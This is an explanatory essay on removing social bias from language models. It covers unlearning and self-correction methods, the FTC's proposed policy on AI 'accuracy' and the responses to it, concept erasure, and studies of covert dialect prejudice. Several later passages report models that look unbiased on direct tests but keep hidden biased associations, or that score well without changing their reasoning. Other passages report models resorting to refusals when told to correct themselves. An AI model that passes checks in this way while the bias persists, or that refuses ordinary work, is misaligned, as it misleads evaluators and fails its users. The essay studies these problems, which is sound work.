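Editing a model's weights makes a lasting change, as when Limisiewicz and colleagues weakened the influence of job titles on pronouns in Llama 2. A related technique, unlearning, comes from efforts to stop models from reproducing private or copyrighted text. It runs training partly in reverse, adjusting the weights to make chosen passages less probable.

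Finally, developers can leave the model as it is and instruct it to treat groups equally, or have it check its first answer and write a second. This also works on commercial models whose weights are secret, but every extra round of checking makes each answer slower and more expensive.

### Unlearning a bias without reversing it

Ordinary unlearning would be a poor way to remove a stereotype, because a developer doesn't want the model to forget that nurses can be women. Liu and colleagues wanted their method, BiasUnlearn, to stop when the model favored stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences equally often. They trained and tested it on StereoSet. Each item has a stereotyped sentence, a counter-stereotyped one and a meaningless one. The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than the counter-stereotyped one, so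 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage on which it gives a meaningful sentence a higher probability than the meaningless one.

The training combines three goals. It makes stereotyped sentences less probable than in the original model, pushing less strongly as their probability falls. It makes counter-stereotyped sentences more probable through ordinary next-word training. It also penalises the model for drifting from the original on unrelated text, measuring the drift with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Resnik's definition of bias also uses.

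The first two goals push the model in the same direction, so on their own they would make it prefer the counter-stereotypes. Liu and colleagues added two safeguards. They put a small share of counter-stereotyped sentences among those the model had to forget, which slowed the reversal. They also monitored the score for each type of bias, such as gender or religion. If a score dropped below 50, they swapped the sentences to forget with the sentences to learn, to push the model back the other way.

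| Model | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (355 million weights) | 62.7 | 50.8 | −0.2 |
| GPT-2 large (774 million) | 64.3 | 50.6 | −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B (7 billion) | 65.2 | 49.9 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (8 billion) | 67.7 | 51.7 | −0.4 |

These are good results, especially compared with those of BiasEdit, an earlier weight-editing method. In the same comparison, BiasEdit took Llama 3 past the even split to 45.2 and lowered its language score by 26 points. The safeguards in BiasUnlearn seem to matter. After 1,000 training steps on GPT-2 large, the stereotype score was 53.7 with the full method, 44.7 without the counter-stereotyped sentences in the set to forget, and 43.1 without the penalty for drifting.

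The effect also carried over to CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentences the training had not used, where Llama 3's score fell from 60.3 to 49.6 for gender and from 74.3 to 52.4 for religion. Liu and colleagues then added the weight changes learned on the base model to the chat version of Llama 3, and its StereoSet score fell from 66.0 to 50.8 without further training. They conclude that the bias is acquired during pretraining and survives later training. Resnik would agree, but here a few hundred steps of training were enough to change the score.

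A model can score 50 and still have strong preferences, though, because preferences in opposite directions can cancel out, as with a zero on BBQ. The datasets also leave out many countries, ethnic groups and religions, so nobody knows how the method affects bias towards them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different biases can share features inside the model, so correcting one can shift another. The study *No Free Lunch* examined this problem directly.

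### Teaching a model to correct itself

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a stereotype can enter at any step. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this by forcing models to start from a biased step. In one example, the model had to compare two candidates for chief executive, starting from the premise that the job requires dominance, which favoured the man. In 12% to 33% of cases, the models then wrote something like "Wait" or "But", which could signal a correction, but they usually still reached the biased conclusion.

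Simply telling ordinary models to review their answers made them less accurate in tests by Feng and colleagues. Accuracy on BBQ, the multiple-choice test about ambiguous scenes, fell from 95.2% to 91.0% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and from 69.8% to 50.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Feng and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B to correct itself. They first showed it biased answers paired with corrected ones. Next they gave it the opening steps of chains of reasoning and trained it to prefer fair continuations to biased ones. An extra term in the penalty discouraged it from improving only on the easy questions. Finally, the model revised its own answers to questions that had no answer key, and the researchers kept a revision for training only if the last three attempts reached the same conclusion.

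On 1,000 BBQ questions, the trained model answered 97.4% correctly, compared with 91.1% for the original, so errors fell from 89 to 26. Wrong answers with stereotyped reasoning fell from 26 to 6, though their share of all errors fell only from 29.2% to 23.1%. Across all the reasoning steps the models wrote, the share containing stereotypes fell only from 9.3% before training to 8.0% afterwards. The trained model apparently still brought up stereotypes almost as often, but was much less likely to base its answer on them. This is close to Narayanan's suggestion to leave a machine's knowledge alone and change how it acts on that knowledge.

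BBQ is an easy test for this model because the researchers had trained it on 10,000 BBQ questions with explanations written by GPT-4o. The gain on BBQ was also smaller in their main comparison, from 95.2% to 97.0%. On tests it had not trained on, the model's score rose from 52.2 to 65.8 for loan decisions and from 68.8 to 71.2 for CrowS-Pairs, but stayed about the same for toxic comments. The training in self-correction seems to have done more than familiarize the model with the questions. A control model trained only on fair answers lost an average of 34 points across eight tests when told to review its work, while the version trained to correct itself gained slightly.

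*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. For example, given the claim that women are too emotional to lead, one exercise has the model consider an individual, such as Angela Merkel, and adjust the judgement in light of her record. Another has it imagine the situation of a woman whose colleagues keep doubting her. The researchers taught the exercises through examples in the prompt, through further training, or by having the model apply them to its own first answer.

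They tested three models, the largest with 70 billion weights, on five bias benchmarks. They measured bias as the distance between a model's score and that of an unbiased model, averaged across the benchmarks. The best result was an average distance of 2%, with 90% accuracy on tests of general reasoning. Revising the first answer accounted for most of the improvement, while training alone helped only modestly. After training on gender alone, bias against other groups also fell, by up to 14.8%.

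The psychology itself probably doesn't explain these results. One of the more effective exercises prompts the model to recall a pleasant encounter with a member of the group, but a language model has had no such encounters. All five exercises worked about equally well, so the benefit may come mainly from having the model reconsider its answer in a structured way. Raj and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the model now processes social cues differently or has just become better at producing answers that score well.

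### Sensitivity to wording

A method can lower the average bias and still leave the model sensitive to how a question is worded. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) compared negatively worded BBQ questions, such as who struggled with a task, with neutral or positive ones about the same stereotypes. On questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B had a bias score of 28.1 with the negative wording, leaning towards the stereotype, and −13.3 with the other wording, leaning against it. Because the two biases run in opposite directions, they average only about 7.

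One debiasing method has four steps, each requiring a separate response from the model. The model answers the question, rewrites it with the opposite framing, writes a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revises its answer. Across eight open models, this reduced average bias on the BBQ benchmark by 93% and the gap between the two framings by 92%. Older prompt-based methods also lowered average bias, but often left much of the gap.

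In Llama 3.1 8B, simply having the model revise its answer cut the bias score for disability from 7.0 to 1.5, and the full method cut it to 0.2. For gender, revision alone widened the gap between the wordings from 3.9 to 5.1 points, while the full method narrowed it to 2.5.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Feng and colleagues, who saw accuracy collapse when they asked the same Llama model to review its answers. The instructions probably explain part of the difference, since a specific procedure gives a model more guidance than a general request to check for bias. The scoring may also explain some of it, because Lim and colleagues used only the ambiguous BBQ questions. A model that had become more hesitant would do better on those but worse on questions where the scene supplied the answer. Feng and colleagues found that models often resorted to refusing when told to correct themselves.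 A developer who wants to use self-correction should therefore test it on both kinds of question.

### Evidence from the strongest models

Almost all these experiments used open models that are far weaker than the best commercial ones. Outsiders can't edit a commercial model's weights, so they depend on the developer's reports for most of these methods. Anthropic uses BBQ to test its models for social stereotypes. It reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in June 2026, performed similarly to earlier models on a group of tests that includes bias, and very rarely refused harmless requests. It likewise described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8. The overall safety results for Mythos 5.1 were mixed, but the decline Anthropic singled out was in how the model handled harmful requests.

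These reports suggest that social bias has stayed roughly level from one Claude model to the next. They compare finished models, so they can't show how much any debiasing step contributed. The audit by Vohra and Ravikiran is stronger evidence that some combination of training methods works, since names hardly affected the ratings, but it can't show which method was responsible either.

The engineers have made a good case that developers can greatly reduce a measured bias, sometimes with little loss of general ability. They have said much less about decisions that affect people. BiasUnlearn balances the probabilities of sentences, and the self-correction studies mostly score answers to short invented questions. A hospital that wanted to use one of these methods to shortlist nurses would still have to run its own applications through the model with the names changed, both before and after the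 correction. It would also have to check that the corrected model could still pick out the better applicants.

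## The case that correcting a model distorts it

The great majority of nurses in the UK are women. Suppose a developer thinks this fact puts boys off nursing, and trains a chatbot to tell people that only about half are. The chatbot's answer would be less stereotyped but wrong. People who think debiasing distorts models worry about cases like this. Many of the patterns a model learns from human text are true, and a correction can damage those along with the harmful ones.

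Some research supports the view that correcting a model distorts it. The word embeddings that Caliskan and colleagues studied reflected accurate labour statistics as well as prejudices. When Veloso and Schütze weakened a small model's stereotypes, they also made it less accurate about factual gender.

The Trump administration has built a legal argument on this view. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump warned that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination could "force AI models to produce false results". The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC missed its March deadline. On July 1, 2026, it released a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence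 Systems* (2026), which the commissioners had approved 2–0, and took public comments until the end of the month. It was still a proposal in August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

### The FTC's argument

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Since 1984, the FTC has treated a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decisions. The agency has already used this law against AI companies, including DoNotPay, which had claimed that its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

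The new argument begins with what AI companies promise. According to the FTC, they have told customers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the evidence includes advertisements for Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC adds that people rely on these promises. The law firm Steptoe quotes a figure the FTC cites, that consumers accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time.

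The FTC then argues that a developer can betray this trust by steering a model towards an aim the user didn't choose and wouldn't expect. Its example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions, perhaps "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts". Elsewhere it gives "so-called 'equity'" as an aim that might displace accuracy. The FTC thinks a company has probably deceived its customers if it designed a system to "intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective" and still presented it as accurate. The motive makes no difference, whether the company was following its employees' politics, avoiding bad publicity or obeying a state law.

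The last possibility leads to the conclusion the executive order called for. Federal law can override, or preempt, a state law that conflicts with it, even if Congress never said so. The FTC concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but argues that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5 of the Act.

The main example is Colorado. The FTC objects that the state's original law required AI companies to avoid outputs that might lead to a disparate impact, even through a customer's foreseeable use of them. A developer worried about liability might therefore alter accurate outputs without disclosing it. Colorado has since replaced that law with a narrower one, due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The FTC acknowledges the change in a footnote but says the new version "poses many of the same concerns". According to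 Arnold & Porter, in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the remaining concern is that developers could still be liable for discrimination caused by how customers use their products.

The FTC makes several exceptions. Hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limitations, do not count as deception, though a company may not mislead people about how often they occur. Companies may also restrict outputs for cybersecurity or when the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect the content. Most importantly, a company may pursue any aim if it tells users clearly enough. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and the notice must be more prominent and persistent the further the system departs from what users would otherwise expect.

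### Is there an undistorted model to begin with?

The most common technical objection is that training cannot distort a model away from neutrality because no model was neutral to begin with. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, describes AI systems as consisting entirely of "design choices". The training text mixes facts with errors and conflicting opinions, so a model answers factual questions reliably only if developers train it to. The FTC would call that kind of training "steering" if it disliked the developers' aim.

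The digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) make a similar argument in a joint comment. They cite Resnik's point that a language model's accuracy, strictly speaking, is fidelity to its training text. By that standard, a model that repeats a popular myth as often as people do is perfectly accurate.

ZwillGen also doubts that the FTC can tell when an output is "worse". The firm asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. Nobody can prove that either list is best. Models also tend to agree with their users, who like being agreed with. A developer who trains a model to resist this overrides the user's wishes in one sense, but also makes the answers more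 accurate.

The exception for hallucinations raises the same difficulty because developers decide how confident a model must be to give an answer instead of "I don't know", which makes the number of false statements partly a design choice. The FTC can fairly reply that a developer choosing this threshold is still trying to give users good answers and isn't serving a hidden aim.

A further objection is that reducing bias often makes a system more accurate. ZwillGen's example is facial recognition. Early systems learned mostly from the faces of white men and made more mistakes with everyone else, until developers trained them on a wider range of faces. ZwillGen writes that the systems now work equally well for all groups. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law is less optimistic. Its *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), a comment submitted with eight other organisations,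 cites a 2024 National Academies report on lower accuracy for women and for Black and Asian people. But both would agree that closing such a gap makes a system more accurate, as it did when designers corrected the health program that Mullainathan and colleagues studied.

In *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describes a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men pursued jobs more aggressively, whatever their qualifications. The algorithm had learned a real pattern in people's behavior, but a corrected version would have better served an employer looking for the most qualified candidate, so the correction would pass the FTC's own test.

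These examples refute the general claim that correcting a model moves it away from the truth, but they don't show that every correction is harmless. The argument about neutrality also has a limit. The digital-rights groups accept that a single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, even though accuracy makes little sense as a description of a chatbot's behaviour as a whole. Checking whether half of British nurses are women, for example, doesn't require a neutral model for comparison.

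### What users expect

The FTC's case depends on what reasonable consumers believe, but its evidence on this is weak. The digital-rights groups complain that the agency cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data. According to PPC Land, the 90% figure comes from a Forbes column about research by Anthropic. It shows only that people rarely check answers, which may be because they are in a hurry or the answer doesn't matter much. The Lawyers' Committee cites polls in which many Americans say they distrust AI.

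Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, accepts that Section 5 covers claims about AI but thinks the FTC has assumed what AI advertisements imply without showing that consumers understand them that way. The FTC's own 1984 policy requires outside evidence of how reasonable consumers understand an implied promise when its meaning isn't obvious from the words themselves. The digital-rights groups also point out that advertisements make different promises. Someone who chooses a chatbot advertised as "safe" rather than "unfiltered" might well expect its developer to have altered some answers.

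The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. The most prominent supporter the article mentions is America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, which asked the FTC to adopt the policy "in full". The group claims that OpenAI and Anthropic have programmed their models to treat progressive values as neutral truth, and that a reasonable consumer who sees a product advertised as reliable would not expect this.

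That argument is about political values more than false facts. Some customers may not expect a political slant, but a court can't use their surprise to determine which of a model's opinions are inaccurate. Two members of Congress, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Michael Lawler, made a clearer distinction. They wrote that companies "must not falsify facts in the name of fairness" but must prevent discrimination and stereotyping, and asked the FTC to make sure its policy allows that work.

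### Obeying both laws

Even if secretly steering a model is deceptive, federal law doesn't necessarily override Colorado's. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that the FTC itself has supplied a solution. A developer can satisfy both governments by changing a model to comply with state law and telling users it has done so. Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who advised the former FTC chair Lina Khan, also notes that the deception theory covers companies' claims about their models, not the models' outputs, so a company may make its chatbot as progressive as it likes if it doesn't promise otherwise.

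Courts recognise two kinds of conflict between federal and state law. In the first, a company cannot obey both, but disclosure largely rules that out here. In the second, the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. The FTC seems to rely on the second kind, which Moriarty says courts have narrowed considerably. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

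Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC might defend this part of the argument by saying that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely, because they push developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to explain fully to users. A developer might not know exactly how a round of training had altered its model, or might have to describe different adjustments for different customers. It is also unclear whether the FTC would accept a simple statement that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law as enough.

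This is a reason to worry about vague disclosures, but a poor reason to strike down a state law that doesn't forbid developers from explaining themselves. The ACLU adds that judges decide for themselves whether two laws conflict, based on the facts of the particular state law, and don't simply accept an agency's view. A policy statement also lacks the force of law, but its practical effect could be larger than its legal one. The Lawyers' Committee fears that companies will cut back on civil-rights compliance, even under much older laws against disparate impact, because they can't tell which measures the FTC will treat as deception.

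### Who decides what is accurate

Critics from the left and the right also object that the FTC would have to judge speech. The digital-rights groups compare the policy to an agency announcing that newspapers have promised readers the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Few Americans would accept that as consumer protection. The groups warn that a later FTC could use the same power over what chatbots say about vaccines or climate science.

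Purnell and Thierer (2026) share many of the FTC's aims, which is unusual among the critics. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, written for a free-market think tank, they agree that a patchwork of state AI laws would harm American companies and that Colorado went too far. But they think the FTC has confused a government imposing an ideology on AI systems, which the Constitution restrains, with a company choosing one for its own product, which the Constitution protects. To enforce the policy, officials would have to decide whether a model's outputs matched its company's stated ideology. Purnell and Thierer liken this to reviewing the politics of video games before they go on sale.

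The FTC's choice of examples makes the concern about political enforcement more plausible. CyberScoop counted more than half a dozen references to Anthropic in the footnotes, many of them as examples of ideological bias. Grok appears in a footnote about its advertising, although Musk has publicly described stepping in when Grok's answers displeased him. An owner changing the answers of a chatbot sold as "truth-seeking" seems an obvious example of what the FTC says it wants to prevent.

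Disclosure doesn't fully solve the speech problem either. The Supreme Court has allowed the government to require companies to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial information". The digital-rights groups think this might cover a model's training sources or its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. The rule is much less likely to cover an admission that the company has put ideology ahead of accuracy. A required notice that reads "we trained this model to avoid guessing a person's gender from their job" would be much easier to defend in court.

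The ACLU thinks arguments about truth and speech are misplaced when a model makes decisions about people. Rejecting a tenant because of race is an action, and the law can forbid it even if a computer produced the rejection as text. The ACLU also argues from one of the FTC's own exceptions. The FTC accepts that consumers don't expect content that is "clearly and unequivocally not protected by the First Amendment". Since the First Amendment does not protect unlawful discrimination, consumers have no reason to expect unlawful discrimination either. This argument is strong when a model marks down Black applicants because they are Black, but weaker for disparate impact, because the developer may not know in advance whether a court would find the impact justified.

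The Lawyers' Committee describes a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects Black applicants in similar circumstances. It says that fixing this would be deceptive under the FTC's theory. That seems unfair to the FTC, which could answer that a landlord wants to know who will be a good tenant, and that a system that produced different results for similar people was already inaccurate.

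### When a developer replaces a correct answer

The FTC's argument works best in a case like the nurse example, where a developer knows the right answer, trains the model to give a wrong one and still advertises the model as accurate. The lack of a neutral model is no defence there, because anyone can check the answer against employment records. The shortage of evidence about consumers also matters less, since few people who ask for a statistic would expect the developer to have changed it on purpose.

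The free-speech objection is harder to dismiss. Americans would not normally want a federal agency to punish a newspaper for printing the wrong figure, even if it did so deliberately. But the FTC could challenge only the developer's advertising and use the developer's own training instructions to prove it false, so officials would not have to rule on disputed questions. It could do this without a new policy. The digital-rights groups accept that the agency may pursue specific false statements that cause concrete commercial harm. ZwillGen likewise recommends that the agency keep asking whether companies have evidence for their claims.

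The FTC would have more trouble finding a state law that requires the deception. A false statistic about nurses wouldn't help any company comply with a hiring or lending law. The Lawyers' Committee notes that the FTC cites no documented case in which a company deceived a consumer by trying to follow civil-rights or AI rules. This is only weak evidence, because hidden changes are hard to detect and Colorado's law had not yet taken effect. But if the FTC wants to override state laws, it should be able to name one that requires deception.

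Lending is closer to what the FTC fears. Suppose a bank buys a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. If repayment rates differ between groups, even accurate predictions can produce unequal approval rates, and a developer afraid of being sued might adjust the scores to narrow the gap without telling the bank. This could make the predictions worse even if, as the Lawyers' Committee argues, such systems cannot reliably forecast human behaviour. The bank would have a legitimate complaint, because it paid for the best available predictions and received less accurate ones.

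The developer could avoid this by telling the bank what it had changed and why. Disclosure would not satisfy someone who thinks the adjustment itself is wrong, or someone who thinks the bank should have demanded a larger one. The FTC's theory doesn't address either objection, since it allows a company to alter a model's answers as much as it likes if it discloses the changes.

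## Whether debiasing removes a bias or hides it

When a developer says it has removed a bias from a model, it may mean only that the model no longer shows the bias on a test. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether that counts as removal. The argument began with word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, in which Caliskan and colleagues had found human prejudices.

### Subtracting gender from words

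The title of Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues' 2016 paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, comes from an analogy that word embeddings computed from Google News articles completed with "homemaker". The researchers used ten pairs of words such as "he" and "she" to find a gender direction in the embeddings, then subtracted each word's component along that direction unless the word was gendered by definition, like "queen". They also made the neutral words equally close to both members of dozens of gendered pairs. Before the correction, the analogy that raters most often called biased paired "midwife" with "doctor". Afterwards, the one they most often called biased paired "hostess" with "bartender".

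Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that a word's old gender association could still be recovered from its position among other words, although they agreed that the method removed the gender direction perfectly.

As a toy example, suppose each word has only two numbers, and the first is its position between "she" (negative) and "he" (positive). "Nurse" is (−0.8, 0.7), "receptionist" is (−0.6, 0.6) and "captain" is (0.7, −0.5). Setting the first number to zero leaves 0.7, 0.6 and −0.5. "Nurse" is now no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", because the second number groups the words the same way the first did. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers for each word, so there are many such patterns.

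Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations before the correction, half male and half female, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words after the correction, compared with 99.9% before it. The researchers then trained a classifier on another sample of 1,000 words to predict the original associations, and tested it on 4,000 words it had not seen. Its accuracy was 89% after the correction, down from 98%. A different method, which tried to confine gender to a single number that developers could then delete, removed even less of the association by this test, leaving the classifier 97% accurate.

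Their practical worry was that a program that screens résumés might learn to favour men even if it was never given the word "he", by generalising from one male-coded word to the others around it.

But the experiments probably overstate how much stereotype was left. The most female-associated words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which would cluster together even in a society without stereotypes. "Nurse" is close to "caregiver" partly because nurses give care. The classifier recovered both prejudice and ordinary knowledge of what words mean, and the test can't measure how much of each.

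### Erasure that a probe cannot undo

Researchers call a classifier like Gonen and Goldberg's a probe, a small program trained to predict a trait from a model's internal numbers. They can use probes to define removal exactly. Information about a trait has been removed if no probe of a stated kind can predict the trait better than by giving the same answer every time. Work on meeting this standard is called concept erasure.

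One early method, RLACE, is a contest. As *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it, a linear predictor tries to recover the trait while an editing step tries to prevent it. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the contest with a formula. In the simplest case, with two groups and a label for every text, it comes down to this:

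x' = x − (m₁ − m₀)(z − p)

Here x is the model's list of numbers for a text, and m₁ and m₀ are the average lists for the two groups. The label z is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, and p is the first group's share of the texts. Suppose texts about women average 3 on one of these numbers, texts about men average 1, and there are equally many of each. The formula subtracts 1 from that number for every text about a woman and adds 1 for every text about a man, so both groups average 2. The main version of LEACE doesn't need labels after fitting, and it changes the numbers as little as possible.

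Once the averages match, a linear probe, which can only multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results, can't reliably tell the groups apart. A nonlinear probe may still be able to. Suppose half the texts about women end up at 0 and half at 4, while every text about a man is at 2. The averages are equal, but a probe that measures the distance from 2 will identify every text about a woman. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was nonlinear. The rest of a language model is too, so its later stages may still be able to use what linear erasure leaves behind.

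*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds two limits that matter for hiring. Even when groups have equal averages, a linear score can still tend to rank one above another, which could affect a shortlist. The guarantee also covers only the data as a whole, so men and women could have the same average across all applicants but different averages among the qualified ones.

A stricter standard would make the internal numbers statistically independent of the trait, so that no probe of any kind could recover it. In a general-purpose model, this would remove information that some tasks need, a drawback it shares with the fair representations that Anthis and colleagues discussed.

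Liu and colleagues, who developed the unlearning method BiasUnlearn, would ideally make a neutral word equally probable in two contexts that differ only in the group they mention. They say explicitly that they don't aim to sever the association between a model and particular words. Their standard applies to the model's output, so the model can retain information about the groups as long as it doesn't affect that output. Some post-trained chatbots seemed to come close to meeting this standard until researchers questioned them less directly.

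### Judging speakers by their dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched-guise study from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave language models pairs of texts, one in African American English and one in standard American English, without mentioning race in any prompt. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner began "I am so happy". The researchers used 2,019 such pairs, made from tweets and their translations, and 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect.

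For each text, the researchers measured the probability a model assigned to various adjectives as descriptions of the speaker. If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after the African American version and 1% after the standard one, the model associated laziness with the dialect. The adjectives came from a series of studies, starting in 1933, in which American students picked the words they thought best described various ethnic groups.

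The study covered 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. In the older models GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly tied to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which the students of 1933 had also chosen for Black Americans. In all the models, the associations were more negative than any recorded in people. When the prompts explicitly mentioned Black people, most of the models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, described them more positively than people ever had.

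The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They linked speakers of African American English less with jobs in general, especially jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, but more with cook, soldier, guard and comedian. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

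These percentages don't predict court outcomes, because a real trial wouldn't be decided on the evidence of a tweet. But the difference went in the same direction in nearly every model. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts full of errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling could not adequately explain the results.

To see whether post-training helped, the researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for Black people rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt mentioned race. For the dialect, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. Larger models showed less open prejudice than smaller ones but more prejudice against the dialect, even though they were better at processing it.

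Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides a model's racism without reducing it. Their evidence for this is weaker than for the rest of their argument. They compare GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which may differ in ways other than human feedback, and they use nine prompts for each. They also write at one point that models trained with feedback have stronger covert prejudice, but their comparison doesn't establish this.

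The training may also have fixed the problem it addressed and simply missed a related one, rather than hidden it. The researchers note that the common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that the training could even do some harm. Mire and colleagues found that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, often gave lower scores to texts in African American English.

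### Attempts to repeat the dialect result

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran a more controlled version of the comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They trained copies of one base model, Llama 3 8B, with three feedback methods and measured each copy with Hofmann's technique. They also tried longer training, other feedback datasets, a different base model (Mistral 7B), and about 75,000 feedback examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into African American English. The covert associations hardly changed, and first training the model on example answers made them even harder to change.

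But the associations differed from those Hofmann and colleagues had reported. Llama 3 linked both very bad and very good traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. Mistral showed another pattern. When race was explicit, the top traits for Black people were negative on average in every model, the opposite of GPT-4's flattering descriptions. Barnhart and colleagues warn that this measurement is noisy. The result for jobs replicated better, and with unpaired texts almost every model linked the dialect to less prestigious work.

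These results only partly replicate the earlier findings. They support the claim that ordinary feedback training doesn't change dialect prejudice, but not the claim that all models have the prejudices of 1933. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, and more thorough training might have had a larger effect. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3, which had far more post-training, came closer to treating the dialects alike in one respect, but it linked nearly every trait, good or bad, with standard English.

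Newer studies have still found that models treat the two dialects differently. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models label short texts, each with the same content in both dialects, for qualities such as anger and toxicity. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when a model compared the two versions of a text directly than when it rated each one alone.

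### Word associations in models that pass the tests

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues looked for the same gap without using dialect. The paper is the final version of the 2024 study that adapted a psychological word test. GPT-4 had done very well on standard tests, correctly answering "not enough info" on 98% of ambiguous BBQ questions. The researchers then asked it and seven other models to write one of two labels after each word in a list.

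The score adds the share of words in each of the two sets that get the stereotyped label, then subtracts 1. If a model assigns "Ben" to six of seven career words and "Julia" to five of seven family words, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.57. Random assignment would average zero. In one run with the labels "white" and "black", GPT-4 assigned "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones. Across the eight models, bias was significant for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

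A second test measured bias in decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then had to choose which of them would lead a workshop on weddings and which would lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. The bias was smaller when GPT-4 answered a yes-or-no question about one person. For example, it usually agreed that female students should study science.

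Bai and colleagues report that each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same prompt, which weakens this evidence. Writing "Julia" next to "wedding" may itself have influenced the decision that followed.

It is also unclear what the word test measures. A person asked to pair "Ben" and "Julia" with "office" and "wedding", with no other information, may well conclude that the task is to supply the stereotype. *Could you be wrong* (2025) asked ChatGPT the title question after it had answered one of these prompts, and the reply suggested that the model had interpreted the prompt that way. As Resnik points out, a model's explanation of its own answer isn't reliable evidence, but the interpretation is plausible.

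### Black as a colour and as a race

Sun, Mao and colleagues, including Hofmann and Bai, investigated in *Aligned but Blind* (2025) why a model might pass the direct test and fail the indirect one. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B, using questions about whether "black" is associated with guilt, weapons and negative traits.

| Version of Llama 3 70B | Agrees with the stereotype when asked directly | Pairs "black" with the negative word |
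|---|---|---|
| Base | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| Post-trained | 8.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score near 0% in the first column and 50% in the second. Post-training had therefore almost eliminated one kind of bias and made the other much worse.

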